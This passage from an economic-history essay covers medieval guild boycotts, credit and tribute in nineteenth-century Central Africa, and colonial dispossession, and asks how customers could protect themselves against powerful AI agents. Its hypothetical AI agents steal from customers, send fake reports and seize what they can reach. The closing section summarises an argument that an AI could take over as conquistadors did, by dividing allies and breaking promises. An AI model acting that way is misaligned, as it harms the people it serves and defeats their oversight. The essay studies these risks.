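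Greif thinks guilds' privileges at home mattered more than force. A local guild typically had exclusive rights to retail trade in its town and exemption from tolls. A member could lose these by defying the guild, which gave him a reason to stay loyal. Genoa took its rules seriously enough to question the family of Tommaso Gentile, a merchant who fell ill on the way to China in 1343 and came home through Tabriz during the boycott. The board of overseas trade acquitted him because he had been forced to take that route and carried no merchandise.

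It is less clear that the threat of expulsion kept the Hansa together. Greif argues that expelling Bremen, after it refused to join the boycott of Norway, was a milestone that made later boycotts possible. But von der Fehr and Harbord point out that Bremen's merchants traded successfully outside the Hansa for 74 years before asking to return. They know of no other town that the Hansa expelled for refusing to join a boycott, and in 1388 it deliberately spared the Prussian towns. In the standard history of the Hansa, they found only one merchant who was expelled individually, over English excise duties. He became an English subject, kept trading and made trouble for his former colleagues.

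Von der Fehr and Harbord argue that guilds could do without such punishments if they limited their membership and demanded compensation before they would return. Suppose the guild in the example demands 45 next year for a stolen cargo. This is worth 40.5 today, so stealing the cargo is no longer profitable. When the 45 comes due, the ruler can pay it and resume full trade, which leaves him with 555 (600 for all trade from that year on, less the 45). If he refuses and deals honestly with six boycott breakers for good, he gets only 490. He would do best to rob the six and settle with the guild a year later, for about 789. Merchants who can work this out will stay away of their own accord. Limited membership matters because the guild boycotts only on behalf of its members, so outsiders who come to trade have nobody to defend them.

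The scheme is weaker against a mass robbery. If the ruler had robbed all ten merchants, he would owe 450 and would do better to refuse to pay and deal honestly with six merchants from elsewhere. Von der Fehr and Harbord's own result also requires the ruler's revenue to grow fast enough with the number of merchants.

Compensation was a regular part of these disputes. Bruges paid German merchants 4,111 Flemish pounds in 1360, and 8,000 in 1438 over the murder of Germans at Sluis. There is much less evidence that merchants kept to boycotts because they expected the city to rob those who broke them. Dessí and Ogilvie report in the long version of *Social Capital and Collusion* that after the boycott of 1358–60 the Flemish rulers gave extensive privileges to Kampen and Nuremberg, the two chief boycott breakers. A merchant who knew this would have expected a reward for breaking the next boycott.

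### Were guilds protecting trade or restricting it?

The shorter version of *Social Capital and Collusion* (Dessí and Ogilvie, 2003) rejects the idea that guilds arose to restrain foreign rulers. Most guilds were associations of local traders who never did much business abroad. Their own rulers gave them a monopoly of local trade in return for payments, cheap loans and military help. Dessí and Ogilvie regard this as collusion at everyone else's expense. They also blame guilds for a good deal of the violence that guilds supposedly protected merchants from, because rival guilds attacked each other in foreign ports.

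They doubt that a complete boycott was usually possible. Most large trading centres had at least half a dozen foreign guilds, which competed with one another. When Pisan merchants boycotted Sicily in 1137 after its ruler confiscated goods, Genoese and Venetian merchants kept trading there. Fleets and diplomacy provided some of the protection that seems to have come from boycotts. For instance, Genoa sent its navy after the ruler of Ceuta, in North Africa, seized Genoese goods in 1231.

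The local origin of most guilds is a good argument against the model as an explanation of why guilds existed. It is a weaker argument against the claim that foreign branches could protect their members once they existed, and Dessí and Ogilvie accept that even a partial boycott by a large enough guild could hurt a ruler. The rivalry between guilds is a more serious problem, since the model has a single guild that represents all merchants. Dessi later took a milder view with Piccolo in *Merchant Guilds, Taxation and Social Capital* (2015), which models local guilds as a cheaper way for rulers to raise money than tax collectors and presents this account as complementary to the model of Greif, Milgrom and Weingast.

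A guild's power to control membership and withhold trade protected its merchants from a ruler, but also let them keep out competitors. Von der Fehr and Harbord find that a guild maximizing profit per member would generally want a different volume of trade than the ruler would. Greif accepts that the Hansa, once secure, crushed other groups of traders to protect its own position. The merchants it shut out then lacked the safety from seizure and the good terms that its members had.

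### Could customers boycott an AI?

People have already tried to boycott an AI company, though over a military contract rather than because it took their property. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that in late February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the US Defense Department, hours after its rival Anthropic lost a contract there over limits on military use. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to stop using OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reports that US uninstalls of the app rose 295 per cent in a day.

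The campaign claimed that more than 2.5 million people had cancelled, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, so at most about one user in 360 took part. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reports that the app reached that number by June. Its market share had dropped below half for the first time (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*), but newcomers had more than replaced the people who left. Those who left could also switch to a competitor, so they gave up little by joining the boycott. An AI that stole from its customers would presumably provoke a much larger response.

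How much an AI loses when one customer leaves depends partly on its capacity. If it can serve any number of people, it loses everything that customer would have paid. If computing power is scarce and others are waiting, someone else takes the customer's place and the AI loses almost nothing, like the ruler with ten merchants. A joint boycott could work in that case only if too few other customers remained to replace those who left and the AI still needed what people supply.

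Someone would also have to establish what the AI had done and decide when to start and end the boycott. In 1261 wool buyers from five Flemish and neighbouring towns agreed to boycott any English seller who cheated one of them and would not make amends. They appointed one man in each town to judge complaints. An AI's customers are mostly strangers to each other, spread over many countries, so they would need a body they all trusted to judge complaints and run the boycott. An AI that wanted their trust would have some reason to help them set one up, as rulers helped foreign merchants set up guilds.

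The people most likely to break the boycott are those whom the AI hasn't harmed and who would lose most by giving it up. A company that has built its business around the AI would find it expensive to stop, and would gain an advantage by carrying on if its competitors stopped. Bruges tried to divide the Hansa by offering privileges to particular towns, and an AI could go further by making a separate, private offer to each customer. The customers who accepted might be right to trust it, for the same reason that six merchants could trust the ruler. In TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026), the chief executive Cyrus Beschloss claims that even people who object to AI may keep using it.

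A customers' association would have little leverage over such people because it has no monopoly at home to take away from them, unless it also controls something they value, such as a professional licence or access to a shared market. A government could forbid them to use the AI, but the boycott would then depend on law as well as reputation. The guilds' demand for compensation would be easier to copy, since it needs no power over members and gives the AI a way to end the dispute. After a theft from everyone at once, though, the compensation demanded might be more than the AI would pay to get its customers back.

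Medieval merchants could also protect themselves by staying at home, because a ruler could seize only what they had brought within his reach. People who let an AI run their bank accounts or businesses may not be able to withdraw so easily. If they announced a boycott while the AI still controlled their money, they would be in the same position as the Germans in Bruges in 1378.

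## How have weak producers traded with people strong enough to rob them?

In the later nineteenth century, armed traders came to villages around the upper Zambezi and Kasai rivers, in the interior of West Central Africa. The villagers could not protect their goods by keeping them at home, as a merchant who distrusted a foreign ruler could. Settlers on the Angolan coast sent caravans inland for ivory, beeswax and wild rubber, and some African traders travelled on their own account. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people. Leeson (2007), in *Trading with Bandits*, asks why the caravans ever paid for goods that many of them were strong enough to take.

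The caravans' strength came from guns and mobility. They were the villages' only source of firearms and seldom supplied any. They could pick a weak village, rob it and head for the coast with little fear of pursuit. A boycott couldn't stop this, because a caravan that had robbed a village could come back and rob it again.

### Buying on credit

The villagers could still control how much they kept in store. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a village has gathered plenty of ivory, wax and rubber. After the cost of the journey, a caravan would make 90 by robbing the village and 60 by paying for the goods. It could make 40 by staying near the coast and doing other business, so it robs the village. If the villagers gather only enough to live on, robbery would bring in only 10, so the caravan stays away. The villagers are then safe but have almost nothing to trade.

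Leeson argues that weak producers reduced the threat of robbery by buying on credit, to be repaid with goods they had not yet gathered. On its first visit, the caravan hands over cloth, tobacco and gin. The villagers then hunt elephants and tap rubber, and the caravan returns later to collect what they owe. Its profit is still 60, but it has to wait, so with a discount factor of 0.9 that profit is worth 54 to it at the start.

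| What the caravan does | Village with full stores | Village with almost nothing in store |
|---|---|---|
| Robs it | 90 | 10 |
| Trades | 60 | 54, on credit |
| Stays away | 40 | 40 |

Lending to the village beats staying away if d × 60 is more than 40, which takes a discount factor above 0.667.

By the caravan's second visit, the villagers had ivory it could steal, but they already owed that ivory to the caravan. They had smoked the tobacco and drunk the gin they were paid with, so the caravan couldn't take back its payment as well. They also spread their repayments over months or years, so they never had much in store at once.

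*Self-enforcing arrangements in African political economy* (Leeson 2005) describes how debt gave caravans a reason to protect villagers they might otherwise have robbed. A caravan that killed its debtors, or let somebody else kill them, would lose what it had lent. This works even with a single loan and doesn't depend on the caravan's reputation, because the stronger side has paid first and can get its money back only if the weaker side is alive and working.

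The caravan also had to trust the villagers to deliver. In Leeson's model they do, because a caravan that returned to find the debt unpaid would take whatever they had. But a village with almost nothing in store would lose little in such a raid, and the model leaves out the work the villagers would save by defaulting. If gathering the ivory was a greater burden than being raided, they had reason to deliver only if they wanted more credit later, so the arrangement would depend on repeated dealing.

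Being in debt to a stronger party could endanger borrowers as well as protect them, because lenders sometimes took people as security. When a chief could not repay a trader called Hassani, the trader seized ten men and ten goats. In West Africa, according to *Factor markets in Nieboer conditions* (2009), people lent mostly within networks of trust or against human pawns, people whom a borrower handed over as security.

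Leeson's evidence comes from about 20 European travellers. They rarely mention credit in the first half of the nineteenth century and often mention it in the second, after Angola banned slave trading in 1836 and traders turned increasingly to ivory, rubber and wax. The timing fits his argument that villagers kept their stores low for protection, because they could leave rubber in the forest but could not hide the people slavers wanted. It doesn't prove that protection was the motive, since merchants also pay suppliers in advance where nobody fears robbery.

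### Charging for the risk

Some villages held most of their wealth in cattle and slaves, which they couldn't leave ungathered. Suppose a caravan would gain 50 by robbing such a village. A caravan with a discount factor of 0.9 would still lend, because lending is worth 54 to it. If its discount factor were 0.8, lending would be worth only 48, and it would rob the village.

Headmen commonly demanded tribute before letting a caravan trade, and Leeson thinks villages used it to cover their risk. Tribute from patient caravans helped make up for what impatient ones stole. A weak village could insist on tribute because it could refuse to gather anything for a caravan that didn't pay. A headman might also control the only canoe across a river, or withhold guides. Headmen often asked for things that a robber could not take later or would not want, such as an ox to eat at once, or a watch.

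A village can charge a caravan at most the difference between what the caravan gains by lending and what it would gain by robbery, which is 4 in this example. If the village loses 70 in a robbery, tribute of 4 from each honest caravan covers its losses only if no more than about one caravan in twenty is a robber. The more a village has to steal, the less it can charge, and if robbing it would bring more than 54, it can charge nothing. Tribute also does nothing to prevent a robbery, and a payment to the headman did not help people whom slavers had carried off.

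Some of these payments were probably protection money rather than insurance. One of Leeson's examples is a tax on traders that the missionary François Coillard reported from his visit to Kakenge, a Luvale chief. Macola (2010), in *Reassessing the Significance of Firearms in Central Africa*, describes the same visit, in 1895, when Coillard found Kakenge's place full of men in war paint with bundles of guns. The Luvale had many guns by the early 1850s, and they attacked passing caravans. A trader who paid Kakenge may well have been buying safety from him. Leeson accepts that some chiefs could force traders to pay, but thinks most could not.

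### What the trade cost other people

Credit could protect a village if the caravan couldn't easily get the ivory itself or force others to gather it, and expected to come back. Often these conditions didn't hold. In Ross, Hinfelaar and Peša's *The Objects of Life in Central Africa* (2013), the historian David Gordon describes how the followers of Tippu Tip, a trader from the east coast, shot large numbers of elephants themselves. Tippu Tip also bought four skilled elephant hunters as slaves. As guns spread, armed traders increasingly raided for ivory instead of buying it.

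The prospect of future trade could also disappear when the elephants ran out. Around the middle of the century, according to Macola, the Luvale seem to have exhausted the ivory along the middle Luena river. Villagers who supplied the caravans could also be robbers themselves. Most of the little ivory the Luvale sold afterwards came from land they had conquered from their less well-armed Lunda neighbours, whom they also raided for slaves.

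Caravans and their suppliers could deal peacefully with each other while the people they bought and sold had no protection. Slaves remained part of the trade long after the ban of 1836. Gordon reports that the Chokwe, who lived west of the Luvale, sold ivory to caravans for enslaved women, and later bought slaves with rubber. Other captives went to plantations on the coast or to the island of São Tomé, where they grew cocoa as "contract workers".

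Credit itself could lead to slavery. Ross and colleagues relate the historian Joseph Miller's argument that chiefs and other powerful people gave out imported cloth and drink to make followers dependent on them, then sold some of these dependants for more imports. One poor man, Chibanti, sold himself for three 30-yard pieces of cloth. He used two to buy a woman and a child, and the third to start what became a prosperous trading business. When an interviewer asked an old chief named Mailo in 1973 whether ordinary people had liked the trade or suffered from it, he answered that the chiefs had been very happy.

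### Safe from robbery and still worse off

Even villagers who were never robbed or enslaved could be worse off because the caravans existed. Suppose that without caravans, a village would keep full stores and have a living worth 30. Fear of robbery makes it keep smaller stores, which leaves it with a living worth 20. Its disagreement point is therefore 10 below its no-interaction baseline. A caravan with no competitors could offer credit on terms that leave the villagers with 21, and they would accept, as the shopkeeper did when the agent could flood her with false orders.

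Leeson accepts that a caravan with a monopoly could hold villagers close to subsistence, but he also cites villagers who did much better. One traveller complained that people who already had plenty of cloth from the coast either wouldn't sell to him or asked more than he could pay. Access to other buyers gave these villagers some protection against bad terms, which credit alone could not provide.

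Anderson (2017), in *N-S Trade with Weak Institutions*, shows how policing can also worsen trading terms. His model has a rich country, North, with a capable state, and a poorer one, South, with a weak state. Unlike in Leeson's case, the robbers come from the weaker side, where wages are low. People there turn to robbing traders until robbery pays no better than work, and each government decides how many guards to employ.

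A simplified version with invented numbers shows how South can lose. North has 100 people, who each weave one bolt of cloth. South has 200, who each grow one sack of grain if they farm. Everyone spends half their income on each good. At first, 40 Southerners rob North's shipments instead of farming, so South grows 160 sacks. North sends 50 bolts. South steals 20 of them and buys the other 30 for 60 sacks.

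North then turns ten weavers into guards, and the number of robbers falls to ten. South grows 190 sacks but has to pay for most of the cloth it used to steal. North also has less cloth to sell, because it has fewer weavers.

| | North's cloth | North's grain | South's cloth | South's grain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 robbers, no guards | 50 | 60 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 robbers, 10 guards | 45 | 90 | 45 | 100 |

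North gets all of the extra grain, and South ends up with less cloth than before. If each Southerner could weave 0.48 of a bolt, South would do better without trade, since half its people could weave 48 bolts while the other half grew the same 100 sacks. But Southerners may not be able to switch to weaving one at a time. If North's guards protect only North's cloth, a local weaver could lose too much to thieves, and South's government may be too weak to organise everyone to switch together. South also can't bargain for fewer guards if it has none of its own to withdraw in return.

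In Anderson's model, both North and South gain from North's policing if North can cheaply end the robbery of its own exports. The earlier *Commercial Policy in a Predatory World* (Anderson 2006) takes enforcement strength as given and finds that more trade makes each shipment safer, because it raises the wage robbers could earn by working instead. In the later model, the two countries' interests conflict when guards are costly and the stronger side chooses the number that benefits it most.

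Tribute can hurt the weaker country too. In the 2017 model, if a gang controls the robbery, North can pay it to stop. The robbers then return to productive work, which makes South's exports cheaper, and the rest of South loses more than the gang gains. North then has reason to defend the gang against South's government.

### Which of these protections would work with an AI?

The shopkeeper who buys monthly reports from an AI agent can copy the villagers by keeping most of her money out of its reach. If the agent can empty her 5,000-dollar account, it needs a discount factor of at least 0.998 to leave the money alone. If it can reach only 100 dollars, a discount factor of 0.909 is enough, as long as she can still stop buying from it after a theft.

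If a person can't stop dealing with an AI agent, the sum it can reach has to be too small to be worth stealing. Villages that kept almost no goods were safe because a caravan had to make an expensive journey and give up other business to rob them. An AI that could break into a million accounts at almost no cost might rob them all for 100 dollars each. Keeping money away from the agent also limits what it can do for her, and she can't put some things out of its reach, such as her shop or herself. The villagers' methods didn't protect their land either, which European powers later took.

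The shopkeeper can also make the stronger side go first, as the caravans did, by paying for each report after it arrives. If she can recognise any fake at once, the agent gains nothing by sending one. If she recognises only half of them, a fake earns the agent 35 dollars on average, compared with 10 for an honest report. The agent's one-off gain from cheating falls from 60 dollars to 25, and the discount factor needed to keep it honest falls from 0.923 to 0.833. The agent now has to trust her to pay, but it can presumably bear that risk more easily than she can because it is far stronger.

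If the agent is buying from her, she can ask it to pay in advance. The agent then has the same reason the caravans had to keep her in business until she delivers. She would need to limit what it could take from her if she failed to deliver, or she might end up like the chief who owed Hassani.

People could also charge AI agents a form of tribute by making each one pay into a fund for victims of theft. Honest agents would have to pay too, whereas they would not forfeit a stake unless they misbehaved. No agent would pay more than the extra it gained by trading rather than stealing, so the fund would be smallest where theft was most tempting. Somebody would also have to make sure the money reached the victims.

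People are better protected when what they supply is valuable only if they give it freely. Suppose the agent wants the shopkeeper's honest opinion of why customers return certain goods. If it threatened her, she might say whatever would end the threat, and the agent would have trouble checking her answer. Ivory suppliers had less of this protection, because a tusk was worth the same whether a free hunter or a slave brought it in.

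This protection lasts only as long as the agent can't get what the producer sells without her. Buying a tusk didn't help a caravan produce one, but an agent that buys a hundred of her opinions may learn to predict the next. She is safer if she sells knowledge that soon goes out of date, such as what her customers have started asking for this month, and if the agent can't learn it by watching those customers itself.

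## When did trade between unequal powers end in conquest or dispossession?

The caravans of West Central Africa robbed some villages and traded with others, then went back to the coast. Other powerful traders stayed. Some came to want the land, and others gained so much control over a country that its people could no longer refuse to deal with them. The table compares four such cases with a fur trade that lasted two centuries.

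| Case | What each side needed | What the stronger side could seize | Who could punish it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banda Islands, up to 1621 | The Dutch wanted nutmeg; the islanders needed food and cloth | The nutmeg groves | Rival buyers, above all the English | The English company allied with the Dutch in 1619 |
| Bengal, after 1757 | The English company wanted cloth; weavers needed advances of money | Tax revenue, and the weavers' freedom to choose a buyer | The ruler of Bengal, and rival buyers | The company defeated both |
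| Cherokee Nation, 1830s | The United States wanted land; the Cherokee needed secure borders | Farms, cotton land and gold | Britain and Spain, and later only American courts and voters | The foreign allies left, and cotton and gold made the land more valuable |
| Tasmania, 1803 to the 1830s | Settlers wanted pasture; Aboriginal people needed their hunting grounds | The grassland | Aboriginal fighters, and in principle the governor | Sheep farming spread quickly from about 1820 |
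| Hudson's Bay, 1670 to 1870 | The English company wanted furs; trappers wanted guns, tools and cloth | One season's furs | The trappers, and rival buyers | The rivals merged in 1821, and Canada took over the territory in 1870 |

### Nutmeg without the nutmeg growers

In 1600 nearly all the world's nutmeg grew on the Banda Islands, a few small volcanic islands in what is now Indonesia. About 15,000 people lived there, led by a group of wealthy men instead of a king. The islanders grew little food and relied on Asian merchants who brought rice, sago and cloth. The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, offered less useful goods, such as heavy woollens, but it wanted to be the only buyer.

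Some of the leading men signed contracts to sell only to the Dutch, but many islanders kept selling to everyone else. The Dutch regarded this as cheating. No court had authority over both sides, so the company judged the dispute itself. In 1609 Admiral Pieter Verhoeven arrived to build a fort, and the islanders ambushed and killed him and several dozen of his men. English merchants also wanted nutmeg, and for some years they helped people on two of the smaller islands resist the Dutch.

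That help ended after 1619, when the English and Dutch companies became allies and agreed to share the spice trade. In 1621 the Dutch governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, invaded with about 1,600 European soldiers, along with Japanese mercenaries and Javanese convicts. His men executed 44 leading islanders and shipped almost 800 people to Batavia, now Jakarta. Many others starved, died fighting or fled. Phillip Winn, in *Slavery and Cultural Creativity in the Banda Islands* (2010), suggests that about a thousand Bandanese remained on the islands. The Dutch company divided the groves into 68 plots, handed them to Dutch planters and brought in slaves to work them.

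The company still needed nutmeg but no longer needed the people who had been selling it. The prospect of future trade deters a thief who would lose the goods along with the supplier, but here the trees kept bearing fruit under new managers.

A seizure of this kind also reverses the effect of patience. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company earns 30 a year by buying nutmeg and would earn 50 a year by owning the groves, which would cost 150 to conquer. With a discount factor of 0.8, the extra 20 a year is worth 20 / (1 − 0.8) = 100 today, including this year's, so the company keeps trading. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is worth 200, so the company invades. The shopkeeper could trust a patient agent more than an impatient one because cheating brought it only a single gain, but a patient partner is more dangerous than an impatient one when seizure brings a gain every year.

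### Weavers who could not change buyers

By 1757 the English East India Company had been buying cotton and silk cloth in Bengal for about a century. Buyers usually advanced money so that a weaver could pay for thread and food while he worked. French, Dutch and Asian merchants wanted the same cloth, so a weaver who disliked one buyer's terms could look for another. The company also had to maintain reasonable relations with the nawab, Bengal's ruler. In June 1756 the nawab Siraj ud-Daulah captured Calcutta, the company's main settlement in Bengal.

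A year later Robert Clive, who commanded the company's troops, conspired with the nawab's general, defeated the nawab at Plassey and put the general on the throne. By the end of 1759 the company had beaten the French and the Dutch in Bengal. In 1765 it gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, so it could buy the province's cloth with tax revenue instead of the silver it had previously shipped in.

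Om Prakash's *From Negotiation to Coercion* (2007) describes how this affected the weavers. They had bargained with the company in a competitive market, but now its agents could impose a price and stop them from working for anyone else. William Bolts, a former employee who had quarrelled with the company, wrote in *Considerations on India Affairs* (1772) that its agents paid 15 to 40 per cent less than the cloth would fetch in an open market. Bolts had a grudge, but the nawab Mir Qasim had also protested, in 1762, that Englishmen's agents were taking goods for a quarter of their value. Mir Qasim went to war with the company the next year and lost.

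A discount of that size could take most of a weaver's income, because he still had to pay for his thread. If a cloth sold for 10 rupees in an open market and the thread cost 5, he would earn 5. At the discounts Bolts reported, he would earn between 1 and 3.50.

This case is the least like a robbery of the four that went badly. The company still needed weavers and went on buying from them for decades. Because future trade was valuable, the company had a reason to keep them alive and working, but not to pay them well once they had nowhere else to sell. Weavers could still run away, sell in secret or skimp on the thread, and some did, but this helped them much less than another buyer would have.

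### Why the fur trade lasted

In 1670 Charles II of England granted the Hudson's Bay Company a monopoly on trade in all the land draining into Hudson Bay, without asking the people who lived there. For most of the next century the company stayed in a few posts on the shore. A large post such as York Factory had a few dozen men. Cree and Assiniboine traders brought furs to the posts by canoe, sometimes over hundreds of miles.

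The company's men could have robbed one summer's visitors, but they would have had no furs the following year. Trapping took skill and knowledge of a vast country, and the company could neither force people to do it nor replace them with slaves. Its men also depended on their neighbours for much of their fresh meat, and they were vulnerable to attack. In the winter of 1754–55 a group of Cree killed the few men at Henley House, a small inland post, after a quarrel over food and women. The company hanged three of the attackers but left the post empty for several years.

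Trappers got better prices when they had another buyer. *Commerce by a Frozen Sea* (2010), by Ann Carlos and Frank Lewis, uses the company's account books to follow the trade at its posts. As French traders pushed further inland from the 1730s, York Factory paid more for furs. Trappers spent much of the gain on tobacco, cloth and other luxuries. They also complained about small-scale cheating. *"Give Us Good Measure"* (1978), by Arthur Ray and Donald Freeman, takes its title from the speeches in which Indigenous trading captains asked for full measures of powder and tobacco. Captains who were dissatisfied with the response could sell their furs to the French instead.

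Carlos and Lewis find that trappers responded to the better prices by killing beaver faster than the animals could breed, so competition between buyers reduced the beaver stock on which the trappers' future bargaining power depended.

That leverage weakened further in 1821, when the company merged with its main rival, the North West Company of Montreal. The next year George Simpson, who ran much of the trade, wrote that Indians had to be "ruled with a rod of iron" and made to feel their dependence. Game had become scarce in many districts by then, and people there relied on the company for supplies. In 1870 Canada took over the company's territory, paying it 300,000 pounds and letting it keep a twentieth of the fertile land. The people who had sold it furs for two hundred years had no say in the sale and got none of the money.

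The trade therefore protected them from seizure by the company for a very long time, but it could not protect them from the company's successor, Canada, which wanted farmland for settlers and had little use for beaver.

### When the stronger side wanted land

In the early eighteenth century, Britain's southern colonies wanted the Cherokee as suppliers of deerskins and as allies against France and Spain. By 1820 the deerskin trade had shrunk, and France and Spain had left or were leaving the region. American settlers wanted land for cotton, and the Cherokee could not make that land more valuable to the settlers by living on it.

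In a letter of February 1803, President Thomas Jefferson proposed using trade to get Indian land. Government trading houses would let influential Indians run up debts, which he expected them to clear by agreeing to sell land. The villagers on the Kasai had been safer in debt because the lender wanted ivory that only they would gather, but a lender who wants the borrower's land has no such reason to keep the borrower where he is.

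The Cherokee had a record that should have earned them a good reputation. Several hundred of them fought alongside Andrew Jackson in 1814 against a hostile part of the Creek nation, and in 1827 they adopted a written constitution. This record did not protect them after prospectors found gold in their part of Georgia in the late 1820s. Jackson, by then president, signed the Indian Removal Act in May 1830, after it passed the House of Representatives by 102 votes to 97. Georgia put the Cherokee under its own laws and gave away their land by lottery. A census of 1835 counted 16,542 Cherokee in the East, and 1,592 people enslaved by Cherokee owners.

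The Cherokee also won in court in 1832, when the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory, but Georgia kept enforcing them and Jackson did nothing to stop it. In December 1835 a small faction signed a treaty that gave up the eastern land for 5 million dollars. The elected chief, John Ross, and most of the nation rejected it, but the Senate approved it with one vote to spare. Soldiers began rounding up the Cherokee in 1838. The usual estimate is that about 4,000 died in the camps and on the journey west. Russell Thornton argues in *Cherokee Population Losses during the Trail of Tears* (1984) that the true number may have been twice as high.

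There was even less trade to lose in Tasmania. From about 1800, seal hunters in Bass Strait gave some coastal Aboriginal groups dogs and flour in exchange for skins and for the company and labour of women. They also kidnapped other women. The British founded a colony in 1803. Its population grew from about 2,000 in 1817 to 12,600 in 1824, and by 1823 it had 200,000 sheep, which grazed the plains where Aboriginal people hunted kangaroo. The sheep farmers bought nothing from Aboriginal people and used convict labour.

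War broke out between colonists and Aboriginal people in Tasmania in the mid-1820s. Estimates in *Tasmanian Aborigines* (Ryan, 2012) and *The Black War* (Clements, 2014) put the dead at more than 200 colonists and between 600 and 900 Aboriginal people. In 1830 Governor George Arthur sent 2,200 men in a line across the settled districts to drive out the remaining fighters, and they captured two people. The Aboriginal people were able to hurt a much stronger group badly, but this made the colonists more determined to remove them. Arthur's agent, George Augustus Robinson, then persuaded most of the survivors to leave for Flinders Island. Of the roughly 200 people who went there, 47 were alive in 1847.

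### Raid or trade

In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney tried to explain how often Americans took Indian land by force instead of buying it, across the whole frontier rather than in a single removal. In their model, settlers and Indians who claim the same land can negotiate or fight. Fighting destroys lives and property, so both sides should prefer a deal unless they would lose little by fighting or bargaining is difficult.

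Their data are counts of treaties and battles by decade. According to Reason's summary, *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next thirty years. After the Civil War, the number of battles soared and treaties stopped. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?* puts the end of the mostly peaceful period at about 1830.

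Other figures also suggest that the fighting came late. Wooster, in *Military-Indian Conflict*, counts more than 1,500 battles and skirmishes between the US Army and Indians up to the end of the nineteenth century, with over 4,000 regular soldiers killed, wounded or missing. Access Genealogy lists 1,065 actions between 1866 and 1891. If the two counts are comparable, about 70 per cent of the army's fights with Indians came in those 25 years.

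Anderson and McChesney offer two main explanations: unclear land ownership and a standing army. Eastern tribes farmed land with clear boundaries that their neighbours recognised, so a buyer knew whom to pay, according to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*. Plains tribes followed the bison, so it was harder to establish who could sell what. Settlers who had to fight for themselves or rely on local militia also had good reason to negotiate. Once the federal government maintained a permanent army, taxpayers paid for the fighting and settlers got the land. Anderson and McChesney add, in a passage quoted by Consortium News, that such an army "creates a class of professional soldiers whose personal welfare increases with warfare".

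This example uses invented numbers to separate the effect of strength from the effect of who pays for the war. A tribe's land is worth 100 to the tribe and 120 to settlers. If they fight, the tribe has a 60 per cent chance of keeping the land, and the war costs the tribe 10 and the settlers 20.

The tribe expects 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, so it will sell for anything above 50. The settlers expect 48 − 20 = 28, so they will pay up to 92. If the settlers become strong enough to win 80 per cent of the time, the tribe will accept anything above 10, and the settlers will pay up to 44. The two sides can still make a deal, but at a much lower price.

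| | Least the tribe would accept | Most the settlers would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched, settlers pay for their own war | 50 | 92 |
| Settlers much stronger | 10 | 44 |
| The same, but taxpayers pay for the war | 10 | 24 |
| The same, and war brings the settlers' side 20 in contracts and promotions | 10 | 4 |

War becomes unavoidable only in the last row of the table. Greater strength by itself only lowers the price the stronger side pays. Anderson and McChesney explain battles by pointing to people who gain from the fighting or don't pay for it.

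Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, studied prices in American Indian treaties and concluded that the government used its military superiority to pay less for land. This finding seriously weakens treaties as evidence of free exchange. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, model this kind of coercion. Settlers first choose how much violence to use, and Indigenous people choose how much to resist. The settlers then make an offer, and full-scale war follows only if the Indigenous people reject it. Violence in the model includes threats, as well as settling in ways that drive away game and spread disease.

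In the model, settlers use violence early because it makes the land cheaper. Suppose that in the first row of the table they spend 5 on burning crops and frightening off game, and this halves the tribe's chance of winning a war, from 60 per cent to 30. The least the tribe would accept falls from 50 to 20, so spending 5 saves the settlers 30, and the result appears in the statistics as one treaty and no battles. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo also find that outright seizure becomes less likely as a people grows more dependent on the settlers' economy, because its weaker position leads it to accept a payment that the settlers are willing to make.

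The tribes also usually had only one buyer. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo note that American law kept individual settlers and foreign powers from making competing offers. Thomas DiLorenzo, in an article for the Independent Institute, puts the total paid for Indian land by the twentieth century at about $800 million, but without competing buyers that sum is a poor measure of what the land was worth.

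The counts can miss a lot. The removal of the Cherokee, for example, falls on the "trade" side of the comparison because it happened by treaty and with hardly any fighting. The end of treaties is also a poor measure of a turn to force. Congress stopped making them in 1871, partly because the House of Representatives resented the Senate's control over them, but officials kept negotiating agreements with tribes under another name.

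The evidence that the standing army was the main cause of dispossession is mixed. Reason dates the permanent army to the Mexican War of the 1840s, and The American Conservative to the years after the Civil War, so it is hard to say what the army's arrival should have changed and when. Settlers without an army were not always willing to bargain. History News Network's *When Numbers Make Bad History* points out that settler paramilitaries received federal money for raids on Indian villages. The Senate refused to ratify 18 treaties negotiated in California in 1851 and 1852. Benjamin Madley's *An American Genocide* (2016) describes how vigilantes and state militia did much of the killing there while the Indigenous population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 in 1873. The federal government repaid much of the militia's costs. The federal money supports the general idea that people fight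 more readily at someone else's expense, but the killing by militia and vigilantes counts against the idea that the army was the main cause.

### Are conquests a precedent for AI?

People who disagree about the danger from AI have drawn opposite lessons from this kind of history. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a small force can conquer a far larger society without an overwhelming technological advantage. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand men, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

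Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors won through diplomacy as much as weapons, by turning local enemies against each other and judging well when they could break a promise. Kokotajlo's talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes conquest as getting people to obey, with each victory bringing new allies for the next fight. An AI could do the same without miraculous weapons. The allies did not necessarily share in the victory, since the Spanish later broke their treaties with the peoples who had fought beside them.

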